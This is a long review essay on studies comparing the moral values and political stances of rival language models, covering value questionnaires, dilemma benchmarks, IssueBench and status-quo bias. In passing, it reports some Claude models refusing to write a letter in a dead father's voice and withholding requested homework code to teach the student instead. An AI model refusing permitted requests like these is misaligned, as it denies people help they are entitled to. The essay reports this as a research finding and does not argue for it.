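A profile is informative only if it stays much the same when the question changes slightly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five models each reword the study's prompts and measured how much the results changed. A value's score typically varied by 9.3% on the questionnaire but only 2.5% for choices in scenarios. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese hardly changed the profiles, which correlated at 0.954 or higher with the English ones.

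Adding information about consequences has a larger effect. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models the same dilemmas with and without text describing the consequences, and the two decisions matched in 73% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. So if two rival assistants disagree on a tenth of dilemmas, the reason may be that the dilemmas were described to them differently.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models value questions under 625 combinations of economic, social, community and hierarchical pressure, with each type of pressure set at one of five levels. Each model answered 150,000 times. Pressure changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism a great deal, but hardly affected those for universalism and benevolence. The team therefore treats a model's values as a distribution of answers across many situations.

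Even the values that a model appears to put first depend on the questions it is asked. Huang and colleagues and Zhang, Chen and colleagues both used Schwartz's ten values, and both tested GPT-4o and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Huang and colleagues used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, on which most of the models they tested put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first and showed little preference for stimulation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used questions from an international survey and added situational pressures, and both GPT-4o and Kimi K2 put stimulation first.

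A model's free-form explanations may reflect how it talks about morality more than how it judges the particular case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. The models' reasoning stayed at almost the same level across quite different dilemmas. The paper attributes this to tuning that teaches models to sound morally mature, although its design doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

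### Ten companies, one profile

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested one model from each of five American and five Chinese companies. They took 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote an action for each of the ten values in each situation, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. They also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, of whom 47 passed the attention checks.

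The researchers compared profiles by correlation, which falls to −1 when two profiles move in opposite directions. In the scenarios, every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. On the questionnaire, Gemini's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, and every pair without Gemini had a correlation above 0.85. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile in the scenarios. Models can match people this closely on average without being as varied as people. In this invented example, two people and two models each face 30 dilemmas and choose between actions that stand for care, freedom or security.

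| | Care | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Average of Ann and Ben | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Model A | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Model B | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Ann's and Ben's profiles have a correlation of −1, because the value Ann puts first is the one Ben puts last. Each model's profile has a correlation of 1 with the other's and with the human average. Someone who asks both models will therefore hear only one outlook, not the two that Ann and Ben hold. The models reproduce the average perfectly, but people in the table who consult them won't find Ben's preference for security.

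Part of the spread among people in the real study is noise, though. Each person answered about 107 scenarios, while most models answered 75,000 prompts (15,000 questions in five wordings). If someone's true share for a value is 10%, a sample of 107 answers will typically miss it by about 3 percentage points. People who saw the same scenario twice in a session made the same choice only 69.4% of the time. Two people with identical values would therefore get different profiles. Comparing two halves of each person's answers would show how much of the spread is noise.

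Rival models can also have the same value profile and still give different advice. Suppose two dilemmas each offer a choice between benevolence and security. If one model picks benevolence in the first and security in the second, and its rival does the reverse, they disagree both times but have the same profile. Huang and colleagues report correlations between profiles, so the 0.99 shows that rivals have nearly the same overall balance among values, but not how often they recommend the same action.

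The options may also have made the models' choices more alike. Two models wrote them, and a "power" option will often be poor advice for anyone, as insisting on being consulted might be for the mother in the example. Models that recognise sensible advice would then avoid the same options whatever their priorities. But people faced the same options and still differed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

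### Values stated and values acted on

Huang and colleagues also compared the questionnaire profiles with the scenario profiles. The correlation was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. They call this a gap between knowledge and action, and conclude that questionnaires alone can't show how a model will act.

The conclusion seems right even if the name is too strong. A person may value power and still see that bossing an ex-partner around would go badly, so answers to the questionnaire and the scenarios could differ without anyone being inconsistent. The similar result for people fits this explanation. Either way, a questionnaire is a poor guide to whether users will notice a difference between assistants. Relying on it would have singled out Gemini as unusual, although its choices in the scenarios matched the other models'.

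Users can ask for advice from another outlook. When the researchers told four of the models to pick the option that best reflected a named value, the models picked correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Telling them to act as a person who held that value made them less accurate, and the largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement. The models therefore converge mainly in what they recommend by default. Someone who knows which outlook is missing can usually get it by asking, but a person with an ordinary question has no reason to ask for one.

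### At one edge of the human range

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They converted the people's and models' answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and measured the distances between the resulting profiles. Respondents were on average 0.527 from the global human average. The average distance was 0.752 for smaller models with downloadable weights and 0.984 for models that companies offer only as a service.

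By a related measure that also accounts for the spread of answers, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from their closest country. Nearly all of this gap came from where the models' answers were centred, though 11 of 21 models also had a narrower spread of answers than any country. The researchers call this "value crystallization" and suggest that training text and preference tuning favour the most positively framed human values.

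The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Most leading models were nearest to the rarest type, which includes 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But in the paper's table, six of the nine models nearest to that type and available only as a service come from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Doubao were nearest to another type, which has a strong preference for power and almost none for stimulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearest to different types, although Anthropic makes both.

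Being far from the human average also doesn't make models close to one another. Two points that are each one unit from a centre can be up to two units apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the average and put universalism first, while GPT-4.1 was 1.027 from it and put stimulation first. The paper says that different models hold different values and that their profiles change from one release to the next. Its plots show the models close together compared with people, but the plots compress ten dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

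The comparison with people is also uneven, because survey respondents described their own lives while the models answered under invented pressures. Those pressures moved some of the models' scores considerably, including those for stimulation and power, and may explain some of the distance from the human average.

### Fewer reasons, and growth before care

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons people and models give for their moral judgments. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. Such posts may be in models' training data, so the team had a model retell each one and kept only those it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, most with a written reason. Ten models from six families then judged each dilemma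 as many times as people had.

A language model labelled the values in the reasons, and people helped group them into 60 kinds. The ten values the models cited most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both lists, so the models mostly cite values that people also cite often, but rely on them far more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

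The comparison is between many people and a few models. A single commenter may return to the same few values as reliably as a model does, in which case the wider range would come from having many commenters. Someone who reads one model's answer instead of 30 comments still loses that range. The gap was smaller when measured within each dilemma. On a scale from 0, where one value takes every mention, to 1, where all are equally common, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Messy comments might also produce more unusual labels than a chatbot's tidy paragraphs.

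Russo and colleagues pooled the reasons the models gave, so their main results don't show which developer's models favour which values. The pooled results still limit how much rival models can differ. If ten values account for four-fifths of everything the models mention, most of the differences between companies' models must be in how much weight they give those ten.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash through their choices in 5,728 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from Reddit forums for advice on careers, friendship, and men's and women's problems. Each had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o had already named the main value behind each option (here, fulfilment for moving and stability for staying), and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values into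 four broad ones.

They then calculated how often each broad value won. If growth competes with care in 100 dilemmas and a model picks the growth option in 60, growth's winning rate against care is 0.6. A value's overall score is the average of its rates against the other three. For all three models, "Benevolence & Connection" scored lowest, significantly below each of the others. "Exploration & Growth" beat it in every forum, although not significantly for DeepSeek's model in the men's forum. The models' priorities also shifted in the same direction with the topic, with security getting more weight in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

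The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would choose growth less often than the models. People who ask strangers whether to leave a relationship may often have good reason to leave. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning each option a single value hides mixed motives. The study does show that three rival models, one of them Chinese, ranked care last on the same thousands of dilemmas.

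That result seems at odds with Russo and colleagues' finding that models mentioned care more often than people did (12.7% of mentions versus 3.9%). Models might mention care often and still recommend the more independent course, which would be another gap between their stated and chosen values. But the two studies used different models and dilemmas, and the later study's broad category includes loyalty and commitment as well as kindness, so this is only a possibility.

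### Where developers differ

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that developers' models have different priorities. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. To make the choice harder, the team also wrote versions in which the user clearly favors one of the values.

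Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and placed every response on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve placements on whichever of the two values divides the models more. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the result is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement.

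At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000, which is under a quarter of all the requests. The second figure is more informative because twelve models make 66 pairs, so it is easy for at least one pair to disagree. The disagreement score also doesn't separate differences between models from variation in one model's repeated answers.

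Researchers compared the values that models expressed in response to 43,960 requests on which the models strongly disagreed. Claude models stood out for expressing ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's for efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but these differences showed no clear division by company.

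Some of the differences would be obvious to a user. One user asked for a letter in the voice of her dead father, using his nickname for her and his favourite sayings. Unlike the other nine models, three Claude models declined to write as the father and offered sympathy instead. When a student asked for a simple sorting program for homework due the next day, three Claude models offered to teach the method instead of supplying the code.

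These patterns come from requests chosen because models disagreed on them, so they can't show how often a typical user would notice a difference. Claude also produced the value list, the scale and the placements, which may have made some differences easier to detect than others. Models from the same company disagreed too. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 26,295 requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed with one another and 20,790 on which Anthropic's did.

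Part of the reason may be how developers describe the behaviour they want. Three judge models assessed whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which they strongly disagreed. In a second comparison, the rate was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest.

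Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that when five different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. In one case, the principle of assuming that users have good intentions favoured answering, while a safety rule favoured refusing. Pairs of judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, and some of their disagreements were about what the rules meant. If the written guidance doesn't settle a hard trade-off, a model's behaviour depends more on the rest of its training, and models from the same company can differ, as rivals can.

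In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that models' moral judgments differed by developer, even though he had not chosen cases to make them disagree. He used 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from an earlier survey of Americans. The descriptions are based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop and which explains moral intuitions by concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. One loyalty item describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Twenty-one models from six companies rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

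Most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about loyalty. When Kirgis plotted the models by their ratings, models from the same company tended to cluster. These differences overlap with political ones, which a separate body of research covers.

He writes in his abstract that models differ more from each other and from people as they become more capable. His results mainly support the claim about people. Models can move away from people without moving apart from each other. For example, if human opinion is at 0 on a line and two rival models are at 1 and 1.5, their successors could be at 2 and 2.5, further from people but still 0.5 apart. In the study, larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google moved away from the human average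 in the same direction, with less weight on loyalty and authority. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the human average.

Kirgis calls the results preliminary because the sample of questions and answers is small and there is only one human survey. The trend isn't settled either, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely.

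### Easy cases and hard trade-offs

These studies would be consistent if models agreed on easy cases and disagreed on hard ones. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how the researchers chose their cases.

| Study | How the researchers chose the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reddit posts, without the most straightforward ones | Profiles almost identical |
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit dilemmas, not selected for disagreement | Care ranked last by all three models |
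| Kirgis | Standard descriptions of wrongdoing | Ratings cluster by company |
| Russo and colleagues | Reddit dilemmas at every level of human agreement | Models match people less when people are divided |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The 1,000 Reddit posts that divided commenters most, out of 3,272 | Same first verdict on 53% to 66% |
| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Written to force trade-offs; value patterns taken from those that divided models | Priorities differ by company |

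A "hard" case here can be one that divides models or one that divides people. Cases that divide people are the more useful test, because selecting cases on which models disagree guarantees that the models will differ. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used cases that divide people in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame, using five possible verdicts, in posts from the same forum that Russo and colleagues used.

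Before seeing each other's answers, Claude and GPT gave the same verdict on 66.1% of the posts, GPT and Gemini on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on 53.0%. These figures include a good deal of chance agreement, because "not at fault" was the most common verdict for every model. GPT chose it in 84.9% of its answers when paired with Gemini, and Gemini chose it in 50.9%. If the two models chose independently at those rates, they would both choose it 43% of the time (0.849 × 0.509), and matches on the other four verdicts could add up to 7 points. Chance agreement is therefore between 43% and 51%, and the observed 53.6% is only a little above that range. For Claude and GPT, the same calculation gives 44% to 53%, against an observed 66.1%.

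Rival models therefore do disagree on hard cases. Gemini found the person who wrote the post at fault about a third of the time, far more often than GPT or Claude did. The choice of assistant could well affect whether someone who asks about a quarrel is told they were wrong. However, the researchers ran each debate only once, so some of the disagreement may be variation that the same model would show if asked again. They also left out the less contested posts, so the results don't measure how much more often the models agree on easy ones.

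The models' reasons differed less than their verdicts. A labelling model assigned each explanation up to five values from a list of 48. GPT appealed more to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while the other two appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. When two models agreed on a verdict, the overlap of their values (the number they shared divided by the number that either used) was about 0.4 to 0.5. If two models each used five values and shared three, the overlap would be 3/7, or 0.43. But when the labelling model labelled the same explanations twice, its two sets of labels overlapped by only 0.64, and its labels overlapped with a human labeller's by 0.53. Models that reach the same verdict therefore cite values that are almost as similar as this labelling method can measure.

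Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who called an action acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas it rose to about 0.34 for GPT models. It was still about 0.3 when the researchers mixed answers from several companies' models. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.3 means that the mixed answers split about 80 to 20. Mixing would have closed much more of the gap if rival models disagreed with each other as people do. The models usually defaulted to a single verdict on these dilemmas, most often "acceptable", so rivals can also take the same side on questions that divide the public.

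The evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Rival models balance values similarly overall, but they disagree more on individual cases where people are divided or the developer's guidance conflicts. Their disagreements don't reproduce the range of human opinion.

How a user asks for a second opinion can matter as much as which company's model they ask. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had the models answer in turn, with the second seeing the first's verdict before giving its own. GPT agreed with Claude immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, compared with 66.1% when they answered separately. When GPT went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%. Pasting one assistant's answer into another can hide a disagreement or create one, so getting an independent view requires asking the second assistant the original question without showing it the first answer.

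## Do rival models take the same political positions?

Rival companies have more reason to differ on politics than on metaphors, and Elon Musk's xAI markets its Grok models as politically different from the rest. Two assistants can differ in stance, which is whether their writing favours or opposes something such as gun control. One may also decline to answer where the other takes a side, or both may favour the same goal but mention different ways to reach it. Early research mainly measured stance, using quizzes.

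### Political quizzes

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". People choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. In 2023 and 2024, researchers often gave it to chatbots, usually a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but some researchers still test chatbots this way.

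Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier papers had pressed models to pick an option. They gave the Political Compass quiz to ten models without that instruction. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant one gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. In 95 of the 100 unusable answers the researchers read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore makes a model take a side when it would otherwise have given a balanced answer.

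Models also respond differently to pressure to pick an answer. The team tried stronger instructions, including a claim that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. GPT-4 still hardly ever picked an option, while an early model from the French company Mistral always did. The results of a forced-choice quiz therefore depend on a model's obedience as well as its politics.

Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. The team introduced the statements in ten ways that meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model's did so on 14.

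These swings can change how alike two models look. When the question asked how the models "perceive" each statement, Mistral scored −6.0 on the economic scale and −3.5 on the social one, while GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9, about 4.8 points away (√(4.5² + 1.6²)). With other wordings, Mistral scored −3.6 and −5.2 and GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 and −4.4, only 0.9 points apart. Each model moved about 3 points, so a gap of that size between two companies' models could come from wording alone.

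The quiz is still somewhat informative, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. The paper accepts that fixed answer choices can't capture open-ended reasoning. The quiz seems reasonable for finding a model's broad political direction, but not for measuring small differences between rivals.

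### Essays, poems and speeches on 212 issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tests models with requests for writing help, which people often ask chatbots for, instead of the quiz. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations and narrowed them down to about 32,100 English messages about politics. They used software to group similar messages and drew 212 issues from the groups, including capitalism, cryptocurrency regulation and the Yugoslav Wars.

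They then made templates from the messages that asked for writing help. Annotators removed the issue and any opinion about it but kept everything else, even the spelling. For example, a misspelt request for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue the researchers inserted. Each issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. The experiments combined every version of every issue with 1,000 templates, which produced 636,000 prompts for each model.

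Another model, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, rated each text from 1 (only positive about the issue) to 5 (only negative), with 3 for neutral or ambivalent texts and a separate label for refusals. On 500 answers that people had also labelled, it scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. When it erred, it usually confused "only" with "mostly" positive or negative, and it almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one.

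The team tested ten models from six families, but none from Anthropic or Google. They ran most of the tests in November 2024 and added Grok and DeepSeek in July 2025. The table covers the largest model from each family. The first three columns show the number of issues on which at least half of the texts a model wrote for neutral requests had the same label. The last column shows the number of issues on which the model refused at least half of the requests for a positive text.

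| Model | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Refused to write positively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 12 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 1 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 5 |

Every model had a consistent stance on more than 70% of the issues, including many on which the public is divided. For example, the models' texts consistently supported reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language. On same-sex marriage, the share of supportive texts minus the share of opposed ones was between 0.91 and 0.95 for every model.

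Users can ask a model to take the other side of an issue. When asked, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues and consistently negative ones on 197. However, the more positive the models were about an issue by default, the harder it was to get wholly negative texts about it. Rival models have similar defaults, so users will probably have trouble with many of the same requests whichever model they use.

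### What a divergence below 0.03 means

To compare two models on an issue, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If P and Q are the shares of each label in the two models' texts, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy, calculated here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the models have no label in common. Averaged over the 212 neutral issues, the divergence was below 0.01 for models of different sizes from one company and below 0.03 for every pair. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity.

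The models could differ more than the figure suggests, because the scale is compressed near zero. Suppose one model writes positively about an issue 60% of the time and neutrally 40% of the time, and its rival does the reverse. M is then an even split, with an entropy of 1. P and Q each have an entropy of 0.971, so the divergence is only 0.029. Two models could therefore have different majority labels on many issues and still average below 0.03. The measure also ignores the order of the labels, so moving from positive to neutral counts as much as moving from positive to negative. But models that really took opposite sides on many issues would score far higher.

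Some of the agreement is also unsurprising, because twenty-five of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which almost any writer would be negative. The study doesn't compare the models with people given the same requests, so it can't show whether the models are more alike than human writers would be.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, do compare models with people, but on a narrower kind of judgment. They asked 26 models from six companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, what amount would be legally reasonable in 25 cases. Some of the questions are political, such as how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal, or how many weeks the police can track a suspect's car without a warrant. Each model answered every question 20 times, and about 250 people answered the same questions. The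 models' answers mostly stayed within the human range but varied less, and they tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations. The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups, which probably made the people look more uniform than they were. They describe these findings as initial.

### Does Grok stand apart?

Grok's positions in IssueBench were similar to those of its rivals, although it is marketed as different. It differed from the other families more than any model except DeepSeek-v3, but it was still within 0.03 of every rival. In the table, it was consistently positive on 59 issues, in the middle of the range, and consistently negative on 37, a lower count than four of the five other models. It stood out slightly for neutrality, and it gave purely positive texts on only 4 issues, compared with 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of its positive texts mentioned some drawback.

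An earlier comparison found a wider gap between Grok and one of its rivals. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers had tagged each person with political themes, so they could average the ratings of people tagged with a theme such as environmentalism.

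In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than Grok to people associated with progressive causes, and Grok was relatively more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The American models fell into two groups, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's close to Grok and Meta's close to Gemini.

Neither study is strong evidence about the Grok that people use now, because the first tested a small model and the second tested Grok 1.5, from 2024. xAI can also add instructions to its consumer chatbot that researchers who use the model directly would not see. Grok's measured stances are less unusual than its marketing suggests, but later versions could differ.

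### Where a model comes from

Buyl and colleagues found larger differences between regions. They questioned each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the Chinese models also differed from one another. Alibaba's model was closer to Western positions than that of Baidu, which makes products mainly for the Chinese market.

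The study also included European models. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier when it answered in French and Spanish. Teuken is small, and one unusual model is weak evidence about European developers in general. IssueBench included no European models.

Two features of the method can exaggerate the gaps between models. First, each model rated its own descriptions, so a model that tends to give higher ratings will appear to favour more people than a rival, even if their descriptions are the same. Second, several of the charts show how far each model's ratings are from the average across models. Suppose model A rates environmentalists at 0.70 and nationalists at 0.50, while model B rates them at 0.66 and 0.54. Both rate environmentalists higher. But subtracting the averages, 0.68 and 0.52, leaves A at +0.02 and −0.02 and B at −0.02 and +0.02,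 which makes them look like opposites. Models can therefore share most of their preferences and still differ consistently in the rest.

IssueBench fits this interpretation. Few issues clearly divided the models it tested, and the two that divided them most were both about Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutral texts about internet restrictions in China, while the other models wrote negative ones. Qwen and DeepSeek also wrote mostly positive texts about China's political system. Yet DeepSeek-v3 and a Qwen model, both Chinese, were the least similar pair in the study, so their shared country of origin made them alike on those two issues but not overall.

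*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) looked more closely at such topics. Lim and Röttger combined 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news with 100 IssueBench templates in English and Chinese. Two American and two Chinese models wrote the texts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. The table gives the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones.

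| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

In English, all four models were more often negative than positive on the China issues, and their scores were within 14 points of one another, compared with a spread of 39 points in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's score differed by about 36 points between the two languages, but in English it was only 8 points from Qwen-3's. Someone using GPT-4o-mini in English would therefore see a bigger change by switching to Chinese than by switching to the Chinese model Qwen-3.

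Lim and Röttger used IssueBench's divergence measure to compare the effects of language and country of origin on each issue. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.066, and changing the country of origin 0.056. Origin mattered more on some US issues, such as economic policy and the response to natural disasters and pandemics. Both averages are about twice the largest gap between any two models in IssueBench. This is unsurprising because Lim and Röttger took their issues from each country's news about the other.

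In the table, a positive text about a "US issue" is not always friendly to the United States, because one of those issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against it. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts turn models against the United States, and their examples of individual issues support this, but the overall scores show such a shift only for the two Chinese models. The American models became more positive on US issues when prompted in Chinese, partly because they wrote more favourably about topics like cooperation between China and Russia. The study also can't separate the effects of a company's deliberate choices from those of its training data.

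### Declining to answer

Refusals need to be counted separately because a model that declines to answer hasn't taken a side. If a researcher counts refusals as neutral, a model that won't discuss a protest will look the same as one that describes both sides of it, though the person asking gets very different responses.

Models rarely refused outright in the writing tests. In IssueBench, the smallest Llama refused neutral requests at least half the time on one issue, and none of the other nine models did so on any. Refusals rose when the request called for a positive text, and companies differed. The number of issues on which a model refused at least half the time ranged from 1 for DeepSeek-v3 to 24 for the smallest Llama. Some of those issues were probably the ones about crime and hatred. Requests for negative texts produced almost no refusals.

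In the bilingual study, refusals made up at most 1.7% of any model's English texts. In Chinese texts on the China issues, they rose to 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.3% for Qwen-3, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. But the Chinese models differed from the American ones mostly in what they wrote when they did not refuse.

Companies can also quickly change what their chatbots refuse to answer. Lim and Röttger recount that DeepSeek's chatbot at first frankly answered questions about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed protesters in 1989, but later refused to answer them. Such a change may come more from a filter around the model than from the model itself, so a test of the underlying model could miss it.

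### Keeping whatever is already in place

Models seem to share a bias toward existing policy that is separate from any left or right leaning. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for it in a 2026 paper in *Environmental Research Communications*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one case, in which a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate. The pause would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot's answer is no. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot's answer is to keep it.

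The researchers wrote 24 scenarios that set emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each plan once as new and once as existing. Six chatbots each answered all 4,800 versions (24 × 100 × 2). On average they recommended going ahead with about 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

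Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) says that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. As ScholarPeer points out, that figure is an odds ratio, and the recommendation was only about twice as common. The two averages alone, 70% and 34%, give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The higher figure presumably comes from comparing answers to similar scenarios.

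Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in recommendations. This suggests that rivals were about equally willing to say "go ahead", though it doesn't by itself show that the wording affected them equally. Earlier, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found that wording also affected OpenAI's models, which favoured whichever split of public funds the question described as current, although GPT-4o did so less.

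Another possible explanation is that models simply tend to say no. In the wind turbine example, "no" is the cautious answer to both questions, so a model with this tendency would also appear to favour the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports such a tendency in moral dilemmas, alongside a preference for inaction. Wynes and colleagues used two phrasings of each dilemma, which may help to separate the two explanations. Either way, two assistants with the same habit will tend to agree on a question as the user worded it, and both may change their advice if the user reverses the question.

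### Which solutions models bring up

Two assistants can support the same goal and still lead a reader towards different policies. For example, one might write about carbon taxes whenever someone asks about climate change, while the other writes about planting trees. Both favour cutting emissions, so they would get the same stance score.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured this kind of difference in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked 29 models to describe a promising climate solution in one sentence, using 64 wordings of the request and repeating each one 50 times, for a total of 92,800 answers. A model extracted the key terms, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand. They then calculated how often each model mentioned each topic. If a model mentions a topic in 40 of its 50 answers to one wording, its rate is 80%.

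The models included small, fast versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, such as Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers found that the models' answers converge on some climate solutions at the expense of others, and that a measure of overall variety would not show which solutions get less attention. ClimateGPT, a model with extra training on climate questions, helped preserve a broader range. An earlier study, summarised in The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, found that chatbots stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors.

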